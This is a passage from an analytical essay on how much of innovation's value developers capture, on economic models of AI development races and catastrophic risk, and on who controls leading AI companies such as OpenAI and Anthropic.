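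An average also hides large differences between companies. *Did R&D Misallocation Contribute to Slower Growth?* (Lehr, 2025) found large and persistent differences in the returns that listed American companies earn on research. *New Economic Forces Behind the Value Distribution of Innovation* (Bresnahan, Greenstein and Yin, 2025) divided companies' uses of new digital technology into small improvements to an existing business and entirely new products and services. Small improvements were spread widely across regions and industries. But they accounted for only about 6 percent of the private value among the top 2,400 companies, according to Digitopoly's *Private Returns on Technology Adoption* (2025). A few companies with rare, novel successes created most of that value.

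Employees receive part of the gain too. In *Who Profits from Patents?*, Kline, Petkova and colleagues (2018) used American tax records to compare companies whose patent applications were initially successful with those whose applications were not. Workers received about 30 cents of each additional dollar that a patent brought in. Most of this went to men and to people in the top half of their company's pay scale, and the pay of new recruits hardly changed. Kline and colleagues think companies were paying to keep senior staff who would have been expensive to replace. If owners kept $2.2 billion and the same division applied, workers would have received another $900 million or so, bringing the total to only about 3 percent of the innovation's value.

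*Private Innovation and Wealth Inequality* (Ebrahimian and Ljungqvist, 2026) connects these gains to the wealth of the richest Americans. Between 1979 and 2015, the wealthiest 1 percent's share of national wealth rose from 23 to 36 percent, and the share of corporate patent value held by companies not listed on the stock market rose from 16 to 39 percent. Most households cannot invest in such companies. In a model where only the richest 1 percent can, their share of wealth rises by about 9 percentage points, roughly two thirds of the actual increase. Without that exclusive access, it rises by less than 1 point.

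The size of the increase depends heavily on the model's assumption about access. When Ebrahimian and Ljungqvist assumed that the richest 10 percent had some access, the increase fell to 6.4 points. They also had to infer the value of unlisted companies' patents from the patents' characteristics, because those companies have no share price. Even the smaller increase is large, but the public could still gain much more in total than the owners do.

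### Kurz's case that market power lasts

Nordhaus's result depends on competition wearing away an innovator's profits. In Project Syndicate's *Market Power Is Permanent, and Technological Competition Does Not Remove It*, the Stanford economist Mordecai Kurz disputes that competition does this. Kurz agrees that innovation raises productivity and that few people would want to stop it. But private ownership of technology, protected by patents and trade secrets, also gives companies power over prices, which economists have usually assumed soon disappears.

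Janeway (2024), reviewing Kurz's book *The Market Power of Technology*, describes how a successful innovation brings monopoly profits, some of which the company spends on protecting and extending its position. General Electric, for example, kept its market power for about a century from the 1890s. Kurz (2024), in *How Capitalism Became a Threat to Democracy*, argues that one or a few firms come to monopolise each industry in this way, and that policy decides how far the process goes. In this account, Americans of earlier periods chose democracy over oligarchy and got a long era of shared growth, which ended when the government returned to laissez-faire policies in 1981.

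Under the formula for the captured share, if an innovator's extra profit shrank by 5 percent a year instead of 20, the share would rise from 2.2 to 4.5 percent. If the extra profit never shrank, the share would be 7 percent, and other people would still get 93 percent of the value. Permanent market power would therefore not reverse Nordhaus's conclusion unless companies also kept far more of the value at the start.

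There is some evidence that makers now keep more of an innovation's value than they once did. Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger, in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (2020), estimated that the average American markup, the percentage by which a price exceeds the cost of producing one more unit, rose from 21 percent in 1980 to 61 percent in 2016. Companies that already had high markups accounted for most of the increase, and the typical company's markup barely changed. But a higher markup doesn't necessarily mean a higher profit, because this measure excludes many fixed costs. A software company that spends heavily on development, for example, has to charge far more than the cost of one more copy to recover that spending.

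ITIF's *Monopoly Myths* (2020) rejects the idea that monopolies have taken income from workers. It attributes labour's falling share of American income mostly to rising rents, including the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves. It also finds that profits and interest together took about the same share as 90 years earlier. This is a fair objection to blaming monopoly profits for the whole decline, but it is weak evidence about innovators in particular, because their profits could grow while other companies' profits shrank.

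The patent values from Ebrahimian and Ljungqvist suggest that Nordhaus's figure of 2.2 percent may be too low. They estimate that corporate innovation creates private gains, after research costs, worth about 2 percent of American wealth each year. That is about 9 percent of the country's annual income, since its wealth was roughly four times its income. Jones and Summers valued a year's innovation at 36 percent of income before their corrections, so innovators would keep about a quarter of the value. This comparison is crude, and part of a patent's value comes from taking business from rivals, which adds nothing to society's total, but the true share could still be several times Nordhaus's figure.

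### Harm and control

Most of these estimates leave out harm to outsiders. Productivity statistics included the better engines that leaded petrol made possible, but not the harm the lead did to children. Jones and Summers raised their estimate to account for longer lives but deducted nothing for pollution. Suppose an innovation brings benefits worth $100 billion and causes $120 billion of damage to health. Its developers would still keep 2.2 percent of the benefits, but everyone else would be better off without it.

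Profit is also a poor measure of control. The American government did not build the first atomic bombs to sell them and made no profit from them, but a handful of people decided how to use them. A company can likewise give a product away and still decide who may use it and on what terms.

The statistics are evidence against the idea that the owners of new technology usually keep most of its value. Even if the captured share were ten times Nordhaus's estimate, nearly four fifths of the value would go to other people. But the average share could be low even if developers wanted only to beat their rivals, became enormously rich, ignored the damage they caused and decided alone how others could use what they had made.

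## Models of when developers ignore harm to others

Whether selfish developers have a reason to ignore harm to others depends on how their share of the gains compares with their share of the harm, and on whether someone else would build the same thing anyway. Simple arithmetic can show how both factors matter, and since 2025 several economists have published more detailed models of competition between AI developers.

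### One developer and one risk

Suppose a group can build a system that brings it a gain of G. The system has a probability r of causing harm worth H, and the group would bear a share s of that harm. A group that cares only about itself goes ahead when

G > s · r · H

Society gains only if the total benefit B, which includes G, is greater than the whole expected harm:

B > r · H

Suppose an AI system has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 trillion of harm, which is somewhat less than the world economy produces in a year. The expected harm is $1 trillion, so if the system would bring total benefits of $500 billion, society should expect to lose $500 billion by building it. But if the developers would gain $100 billion and bear 0.1 percent of the harm, their expected loss is only $1 billion, so they build it. A group with the same gain that would bear 50 percent of the harm has an expected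 loss of $500 billion, so it stops. The decision changes at a share of 10 percent, where the expected loss equals the $100 billion gain.

The developers in this example keep 20 percent of the benefit and bear 0.1 percent of the harm, so they act as if the harm were a two-hundredth of its real size. If the two shares were equal, selfish developers would make the same choice as society. If their share of the harm were larger, they could be too cautious. For example, a group that kept 2.2 percent of the benefit, as Nordhaus's average innovator does, and bore half the harm would refuse this risk for a system worth $10 trillion to the world. Step 3 of the argument therefore holds only if developers are selfish and bear a smaller share of the harm than of the gains.

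Courts can raise a developer's share of the harm by making it pay damages, but only up to what the developer owns. A company worth $1 trillion can't pay for $100 trillion of damage. If building a system gives it a 1 percent chance of losing everything, its expected loss is $10 billion, so it would still build the system for a gain of $100 billion.

### A rival who would build it anyway

Now suppose a rival will build the same system, with the same 1 percent risk, if the first group does not. The group that bears half the harm then has an expected loss of $500 billion whether it builds or stops. Since it also gains $100 billion by building, it goes ahead. A group that cared about everyone's safety would have no reason to stop either, because stopping would protect nobody. The developers' motives therefore make almost no difference to the decision to build. This example puts numbers on Vinge's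 argument about bans.

It works only if the rival is very likely to go ahead. If the rival would build with probability q, the group proceeds when

G > s · (1 − q) · r · H

For the group that bears half the harm, q has to be above 80 percent. The argument also requires that a second system add no risk. If each system carried its own 1 percent risk, a group that stopped would remove about half of the total risk, so it would have about as much reason to stop as it had without a rival. Each developer is also the other's rival, so both may build because each expects the other to, even if both would prefer that neither did.

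### If the developers would die too

Developers have a strong reason to avoid a disaster that kills everyone, because it would kill them too. But they may count only their own deaths and ignore those of eight billion others. Economists often use the extra wages people demand for dangerous jobs to work out what they will pay to avoid small risks of death. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) uses a value of $10 million per life as an illustration. At that rate, a person would accept a 1 percent risk of death for $100,000. If ten founders shared the $100 billion, each would receive $10 billion and would refuse a 1 percent risk only if they valued their own life at more than $1 trillion. The method breaks down for large risks, since few people would accept certain death for $10 million.

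The leaders of the Manhattan Project faced a real choice of this kind in 1942, when physicists warned that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Arthur Compton, one of them, at first thought accepting Nazi rule would be better than taking any such chance. He later settled on a limit of about three in a million, and the work continued because the calculated risk was slightly lower. With about 2.3 billion people alive, that limit allowed for roughly 7,000 expected deaths. Polborn calls such precision pure fantasy, because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had chosen the right model. The physicists later misjudged the power of the hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll because they treated one form of lithium in its fuel as almost inert.

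*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, works out when two sides that would both die can agree to stop. Suppose winning the race is worth W, a catastrophe costs D, and the first powerful AI has a probability p of causing one. If the other side pauses, a side that builds can expect (1 − p) · W − p · D, while a side that also pauses gets zero. Pausing is better when

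p > W / (W + D)

The threshold is 10 percent if a catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, neither side wants to break a pause that the other is keeping, so they mainly need a way to check on each other. Below it, each side wants to build regardless of what the other does, which is the prisoner's dilemma in the paper's title.

But if the other side is already building, it is better to build at any risk short of certainty, because pausing no longer prevents the catastrophe. A reader of the post pointed out that the leaders who decide might value winning very highly if they thought AI could save them from dying of old age. If they valued winning as much as they feared a catastrophe, the threshold would be 50 percent.

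### Rulers with a large stake and few supporters

In the first example, the group that bore half the harm stopped, while the group that bore 0.1 percent did not. This suggests that concentrated ownership could make developers more careful. The economist Mancur Olson made a similar argument about governments.

*Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) compares roving bandits with a bandit who settles down. A roving bandit takes everything, because the next one will take whatever he leaves. A bandit who controls a territory and expects to stay does better by taking a regular share of what people produce and protecting them from other thieves. In 1920s China, most people in the territory of the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang apparently preferred his heavy taxes to the roving bandits he suppressed.

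Olson called the settled bandit's stake an encompassing interest. Its size depends on the ruler's share of any increase in national income. A ruler who collects a third will spend another dollar on roads or public order if it raises national income by at least $3. He will also spend a dollar to prevent $3 of damage to the economy. For a company with a 2.2 percent stake, the same dollar would be worthwhile only if it prevented about $45 of damage. A single owner of every factory in a Victorian city would likewise have had more reason to reduce coal smoke than the many separate owners did.

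Olson did not recommend autocracy, because the same ruler will raise taxes until any further increase would reduce his revenue. If he expects to lose power soon, he will confiscate property worth more than the taxes he could still collect on it. A democratic majority has a larger stake in national income because its members also earn wages and profits. If a majority takes 20 percent of national income in taxes and earns half of the rest, it receives 60 percent of any increase. It therefore gains from another dollar of public spending if national income rises by more than about $1.67.

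Selectorate theory gives a reason to expect the opposite from concentrated power. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) starts from the supporters a ruler needs to stay in office, called the winning coalition. The ruler chooses them from the selectorate, the people who have a say in who governs. Suppose the ruler has $1,000, which would pay for a public good worth $20 to everyone. If he needs only 10 supporters, he can give each of them $100 instead, and they will prefer the money. If he needs more than 50, each share falls below $20, and they will prefer the public good.

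A large selectorate lets a ruler with a small coalition keep even more for himself. If he needs 10 supporters out of a possible 1,000, a supporter who helps a challenger win has about a 1 percent chance of a place in the next coalition, so supporters will stay loyal for less.

Both theories assume selfish rulers, but they give different answers, partly because Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume the ruler has a fixed sum to spend in each round, so public goods never increase his revenue. In a country of 1,000 people, the public good would be worth $20,000 in total. If that value were income and the ruler taxed a third of it, he would collect about $6,667 and would pay for the public good however few supporters he had. If it were cleaner air that raised nobody's income, he would collect nothing and give the $1,000 to his ten supporters. A few owners with a very large stake in the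 economy might therefore prevent harm that reduced their own income but allow harm that did not.

The evidence for selectorate theory is weaker than it first seemed. A 2003 book by the theory's creators reported that larger winning coalitions went with better public health, more literacy and faster growth, even after accounting for how democratic each country was. *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone, 2008) found that the book's statistical method was equivalent to leaving democracy out. With democracy put back in, 33 of 70 results lost statistical significance or reversed direction. The book's estimate that the largest coalitions added about 13.5 years of life expectancy was more than four times too high. The theory's creators accepted the criticism of their method but maintained that coalition size does predict how much a government spends on public goods.

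Two of them, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, later tested the theory within a single country, which avoids comparing democracies with dictatorships. In *Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance*, they found that districts with smaller winning coalitions received more maize vouchers and road construction. They classify these as private goods, but many people would call a road a public good.

### The first AI race model

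Olson's ruler has no competitor inside his territory, while models of AI races are mostly about what competitors do to one another. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) is an early example that later papers often cite.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

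First suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that slightly lowers its safety level is more likely to win, and the smaller μ is, the more it gains by doing so. But if it would have won anyway, which happens one time in n with n teams, it has added to the risk of a disaster for nothing. The two effects balance when the probability of disaster is

1 − μ / (e · n)

as long as μ is smaller than e · n. If it isn't, the teams take full precautions. With μ = 1 and e = 1, the probability is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. If enmity falls to 0.5, it drops to zero for two teams and 60 percent for five.

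Information about capability makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the probability of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if each team knows its own capability, and it is also 67 percent if both teams know both capabilities. A leader who can see a rival close behind has a reason to take more risk. Adding teams usually raises the probability of disaster too. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

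Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winning team's precautions matter and that cutting precautions always helps a team win. Their model includes no one outside the teams, and a disaster leaves every team with nothing. The danger therefore comes from rivalry between teams that all want to avoid a disaster, not from neglect of other people.

### How many rivals are most dangerous

Later models give different results for the effect of adding competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more companies, a larger share of it goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe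 when it arrives.

Above a critical market size, these companies race even though they expect that achieving AGI would leave them worse off. As in the example with the rival, Wioletta Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but in smaller markets it can also reduce the risk, because companies spend some of those resources on safety. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita adds that companies may ask for regulation out of self-interest, since a rule that binds everyone relieves the pressure to keep up with rivals.

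In Polborn's own 2025 model, the number of companies affects risk differently. Players choose how tightly to restrain a risky technology. Looser restraint makes a player's product stronger, but the least restrained product determines the risk of a catastrophe that hits everyone. That risk is fairly low with one developer, highest with two, and falls as more compete, because a slightly stronger product is less likely to decide who wins when there are many players. The gain from loosening restraint is proportional to (N − 1) / N², where N is the number of players. This expression equals 0.25 for two players, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten.

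All the players end up with the same level of restraint, set by the player who most wants to win. Anyone who kept tighter limits would be less likely to win and wouldn't make anyone safer, because that player has already created the risk. If winning depends strongly enough on having the most powerful product, every player drops all restraint, even if they all value victory far less than they fear the catastrophe.

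The two results differ because the models make different assumptions. In the 2026 model, more companies share a fixed amount of money and computing power. In Polborn's, the only drawback of restraint is reduced strength, and all the products compete with each other. One economist helped to write both papers, so the disagreement evidently doesn't come from a general view about competition. Neither model gives a firm basis for predicting how another AI company would affect the overall risk.

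### What a lab gains from a month's lead

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much of a race comes from ignoring harm to others. In the model, three AI labs compete during a "takeoff" period, which starts with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab spends a fixed 5 percent of its computing power on safety research and chooses how to split the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Slower progress gives safety research more time to reduce the danger.

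A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the danger enough. Gan divides the required reduction into three parts, each measured as a percentage of cumulative hazard, a running total of the risk. The lab requires 0.25 percent because later profits are worth less to it, and another 0.50 percent because it ignores the harm its own catastrophe would do to the other two labs. The largest part, 7.5 percent, comes from competition, since a month's lead improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize worth half the industry's total value. If a rule slowed all three labs equally, the delay would need to reduce the hazard by only the first 0.25 percent, because no lab would fall behind.

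| What the labs take into account | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each races and counts only its own losses | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each races but counts the other labs' losses from its own research | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Each counts only its own losses, but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

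The common rule reduces the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest accounts for 63 of those points if Gan does it first, but only 27 if the labs already count one another's losses. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains about 65 percent of the reduction. In a scenario where the race carries a 25 percent risk instead of 75 percent, the contest's average share falls to 44 percent.

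One lab slowing down alone achieves much less than the common rule. If one of the three labs adopts the rule's pace, the others only cut the share of their computing power used for capability from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading companies signed in September 2026, does not slow the race in the model because it sets no limit on speed. If labs published every discovery immediately, that would work as well as the common rule, because no lab could get ahead. But in practice labs publish late or keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

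These percentages depend heavily on figures that nobody has measured. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the strength of the contest to make racing labs spend half their computing power on capability, so the 7.5 percent is what the contest would have to contribute if the other assumptions were right. The result also depends on safety research making steady progress. If it made none, a slower takeoff would only lengthen the time people were exposed to dangerous systems, and even the common rule would not slow the labs down. Labs in the model also lose no customer revenue by falling behind.

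The common rule in this model is the one that is best for the labs, ignoring the harm a catastrophe would do to anyone else. So if Gan's assumptions are roughly right, three entirely selfish labs would choose to reduce the risk from 75 to 6 percent, provided something could bind them all. Most of the danger would come from their inability to stop together, and the rest from indifference to the public. This weakens the claim that self-interest alone leads developers to accept disaster, but it offers little reassurance about what they will do while nothing binds them.

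### Does a higher risk stop a race?

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models when two companies would slow down without a rule requiring it. At any time, each company can set its speed anywhere from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at its own fixed pace. A disaster can happen only while the leading company's AI is ahead of that knowledge, and it would end both companies' profits for good.

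When the danger is low, both companies race. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and both can keep to the pace of safety research. In between, either outcome can last, depending on what each company expects the other to do. Suppose profits would grow by 10 percent a year if both raced and by 5 percent if both kept to the pace of safety research. Both would do better at the slower pace if racing carried a risk of disaster of more than about 5 percent a year. A company that started racing alone would gain little, because its rival would notice and speed up at once.

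This depends on each company being able to see what the other has built. If companies can hide new models before release, one that stops holding back can build a larger lead, so restraint is harder to sustain. Armstrong and colleagues found that information has the opposite effect, because the teams in their model choose a safety level once and can't respond to one another. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that companies care only about their own profits. If the companies gave any weight to public harm, they would slow down under a wider range of conditions.

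*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that a higher risk does not stop a race. In its model, two players decide when to deploy AGI. The first to succeed gains nearly everything, and a failure ruins both. Since a player suffers the same ruin whoever causes it, the size of the ruin does not affect the choice between going first and waiting. The same is true in the earlier example. If the harm were $1,000 trillion, the group that bears half of it would expect to lose $4.9 trillion by building the system and $5 trillion by leaving it to the rival, so it would still be $100 billion better off building.

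Tan calls the conditions under which both players deploy, even though they expect to lose by it, the "suicide region". This region grows as the possible harm grows. Smaller disasters along the way would not deter the players, because the prize for coming first would remain. Tan proposes two remedies. One is to share the prize so that the loser also gets something. The other is to make whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for at least the damage to both players. No company could pay for the end of the world, and nobody would be left to collect, but Tan replies that the threat of liability could still deter developers in advance, because they can't know whether a failure would be small enough that they would survive it and be sued.

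The disagreement is mostly about what the rival will do. Tan assumes that the race is under way and that the other side will continue whatever happens, and contrasts this with a 2025 model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, in which two players decide whether to start racing. In that model, cooperation is stable if the harm from losing control of AI is greater than the advantage of being first. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which the two countries end up sabotaging each other although cooperation would bring the most growth. To know which model applies, a developer has to find out whether its rival would stop if the developer did, and whether each could tell that the other had stopped.

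There is a little experimental evidence that people respond to what their rivals do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants played a simplified race in which unsafe development was faster. Their choices depended on the opponent's previous move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the company that is behind races until it catches up. But people who run AI companies or governments face real stakes and may behave differently from participants in a game.

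*Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) suggests that safety work could give developers a reason to cooperate. If shared safety research becomes more useful to each developer as more of them contribute, an agreement can be designed so that each developer does best by joining, whatever the others do. Such an agreement depends on developers sharing what they learn, which may also help a rival catch up.

### When safety wins customers

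In all these race models, caution makes a developer slower or its product weaker. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a market where safety makes a product more profitable. One company provides a language model, and several competing businesses use it to cut their costs. Tsoy's example is travel agencies that use the model for a customer service chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers or it is fined. Both the provider and the agencies can make such errors less frequent by collecting more data for safety training.

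Tsoy finds that competing agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. That agency benefits, but the industry as a whole gains no customers. In Gan's model, the wish to take business from rivals makes labs race, whereas in Tsoy's it makes agencies safer. The effect of competition therefore depends on whether safety helps or hinders a company in competing with its rivals.

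The provider has a weaker incentive to spend on safety. Its training helps every agency, but it receives only part of the benefit through the fees it negotiates with them, so it may spend too little. A legal minimum for safety would raise spending by the provider and the agencies. A very strict minimum would also reduce their profits, which might slow the adoption of AI or drive the provider out of the market.

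These results apply only to fairly small accidents, and Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. Customers can leave a travel agency after its chatbot misleads them, but they can't change suppliers after a disaster that affects everyone. Customers may also have little reason to leave when other people bear the harm, as with leaded petrol.

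## Who is building advanced AI, and for whom

An AI developer's founders, investors, employees and directors may want different things, so its behaviour depends partly on who can overrule whom. Models of AI races usually leave out these differences and treat each developer as one player with one aim. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) points out that the founders of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and xAI all set out to build AGI, and that Meta and Microsoft now have much the same goal.

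### Who controls the leading developers

Very few people decide who runs each of these five American developers.

| Developer | Who holds the deciding votes | Who can dismiss its leader | Whose interests its directors must weigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and removes the company's directors | The company's board | Shareholders, people the company affects and a public purpose |
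| Anthropic | Seven founders on most matters, and a trust that elects most of the board | The company's board | Shareholders, people the company affects and a public purpose |
| Google DeepMind | Its owner, Alphabet, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin have about half the votes | Alphabet's management | Alphabet and its shareholders |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | The board, which Zuckerberg's votes can replace | Meta and its shareholders |
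| xAI | Its owner, SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls | In practice, nobody against Musk's wishes | SpaceX and its shareholders |

OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, which requires their directors to balance profit against the other interests in the table. That duty is hard to enforce because Delaware law, which governs both companies, lets only shareholders sue over the balance. They must own at least 2 percent of the shares or, if the company is listed on a stock exchange, either 2 percent or $2 million worth, whichever is less. OpenAI isn't listed, and Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports a November 2026 valuation at which 2 percent of the company was worth $25 billion. Anyone with $2 million of Anthropic's shares could sue, but a person harmed by its AI who owned no shares would need other legal grounds.

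Some AI developers share investors. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft received about 27 percent of the company, the OpenAI Foundation 26 percent, and employees and other investors 47 percent, according to The American Bazaar. Later investment will have diluted those stakes. By October 2026 the Japanese group SoftBank had invested $64.6 billion and held about 13 percent, according to Arab 48's *بمشاركة "سوفت بنك" و"إم جي إكس* (2026). Microsoft and the chip designer Nvidia have invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google has also bought shares in Anthropic. A company that owns part of two rivals loses less if one overtakes the other, so these investors have a weaker reason to race than the players in most models of the race. But the overlap also means much of the profit would go to the same few companies whichever developer won.

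### Promises to benefit everyone

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a "common good principle", under which people should develop superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. Bostrom also suggested that a company could promise to share any profits above a very high level, such as a trillion dollars a year. Making the promise would cost the company almost nothing at the time, because hardly any company expects to earn that much.

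In 2017 researchers and executives meeting at Asilomar, California, agreed on 23 principles for AI, including that it "should benefit and empower as many people as possible." The psychologist Joshua Greene said in *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible* (Conn, 2018) that the principle means, for whoever gets advanced AI first, "It's not yours." John Havens, who ran an ethics programme for the engineers' association IEEE, worried that the benefits would reach only those who could afford them. The philosopher Patrick Lin objected that counting up benefits could justify severe harm to a small group. Since the principle doesn't specify how much people should receive, or when, nobody could show that a developer had broken it.

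OpenAI was more specific in its 2018 charter, writing that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is normally owed to someone who can enforce it in court, which humanity can't do. OpenAI also promised to avoid uses of AGI that would unduly concentrate power, and to stop competing and help if a careful project with similar values came close to building AGI first. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, wrote most of the charter.

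DeepMind's early mission was to "solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else," which leaves open who benefits. Google DeepMind now says it aims to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and DeepMind's founders spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021.

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues turned Bostrom's suggestion about profits into a proposed contract, the windfall clause. A company that signed it would have to give away part of any profits above a threshold, set as a share of the world's economic output. If the threshold were 1 percent, or about $1.2 trillion a year, and the company owed 20 percent of anything above it, a company with annual profits of $2 trillion would give away $160 billion. A court could enforce such a contract, unlike a mission statement.

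### What became of OpenAI's promise

OpenAI once had something close to a windfall clause. When it created a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped the earliest investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything above the cap would go to the non-profit. If a $10 million stake grew to $5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the non-profit would get $4 billion.

The 2025 reorganisation removed the limit. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all shareholders now gain in proportion to their holdings, so this investor would keep the whole $5 billion. The Foundation got its 26 percent stake instead, and will receive more shares if the price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, as Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission* explains. The new terms probably give the Foundation more if OpenAI does moderately well, but may give it much less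 if OpenAI comes to earn a large part of the world's income, the situation the limit was meant for.

At the end of 2025, the OpenAI Foundation's shares and rights to further shares were worth about $167 billion, and it made about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That is roughly $25 in grants for every $100,000 it held. The Foundation had owned ordinary shares for only two months by then, so its grants in later years will be a better guide to how much it gives.

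OpenAI had also planned to end the non-profit's control of the company. In 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, it announced that the non-profit would stay in charge. The Delaware attorney general obtained terms that are much firmer than the charter. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that only the Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, and that they may not consider shareholders' financial interests when they decide on safety and security. A safety committee at the Foundation can halt the release of a model. But when these terms took effect, the Foundation's board and the company's board had almost the same members, so the directors were largely supervising themselves.

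A board can also find its legal powers hard to use. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying it had lost confidence in him. The directors had no duty to increase shareholders' profits. Microsoft, other investors and employees who owned valuable shares pressed for Altman's return, and the board reinstated him five days later. Three of the directors who had voted to dismiss him later left the board, and two of them had no shares with which to resist.

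Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued in 2024 to enforce its original promise. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of stealing a charity. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that he wanted the court to remove both men, undo the reorganisation and make OpenAI return more than $130 billion to its non-profit. In May 2026 a jury found after about 90 minutes that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, and the jury thought he had known about the conduct by 2021.

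The verdict therefore left open whether OpenAI had broken its promise. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) notes that Musk said he would appeal and that a separate question about competition law was still undecided. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk himself had pushed for a for-profit company to compete with Google, tried to control it, and left when he failed. If they were right, the founders disagreed more about who would be in charge than about whether to seek investors' money.

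### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's seven founders had all worked at OpenAI. They designed their company to resist pressure from investors and kept that design when its shares started trading on 19 November 2026.

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes the voting structure in the company's revised prospectus. Members of the public can buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. The seven founders jointly hold a single Class F share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, and they decide by majority how to use it, so four of them can outvote all the other shareholders. Together the founders own only about 10 percent of the company, according to *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026). A single Class T share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect and remove most of the directors. The trust is meant to have five trustees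 with no financial interest in Anthropic.

NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees could not dismiss Amodei themselves. They would have to appoint directors willing to do it. The founders might be able to stop them, because the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Employees vote on such matters through a separate class of shares, which they receive mostly in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. OpenAI's employees had no such votes when they wanted Altman back, and could only threaten to leave.

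Anthropic told investors that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission," according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. It also warned them that the founders' and the trust's interests may differ from those of other shareholders, as UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports. Once most of the founders have left and their special share has lapsed, shareholders will elect about a third of the board at a time, for three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover slower. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that directors would still have to follow the company's public purpose even if someone else acquired the trust's share.

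These rules protect Anthropic's leaders well from shareholders who want quick profits, but they give everyone else much less protection from those leaders. The trustees are the only people in the structure whose job is to look after the public's interests, and the public doesn't choose them.

### The race with China

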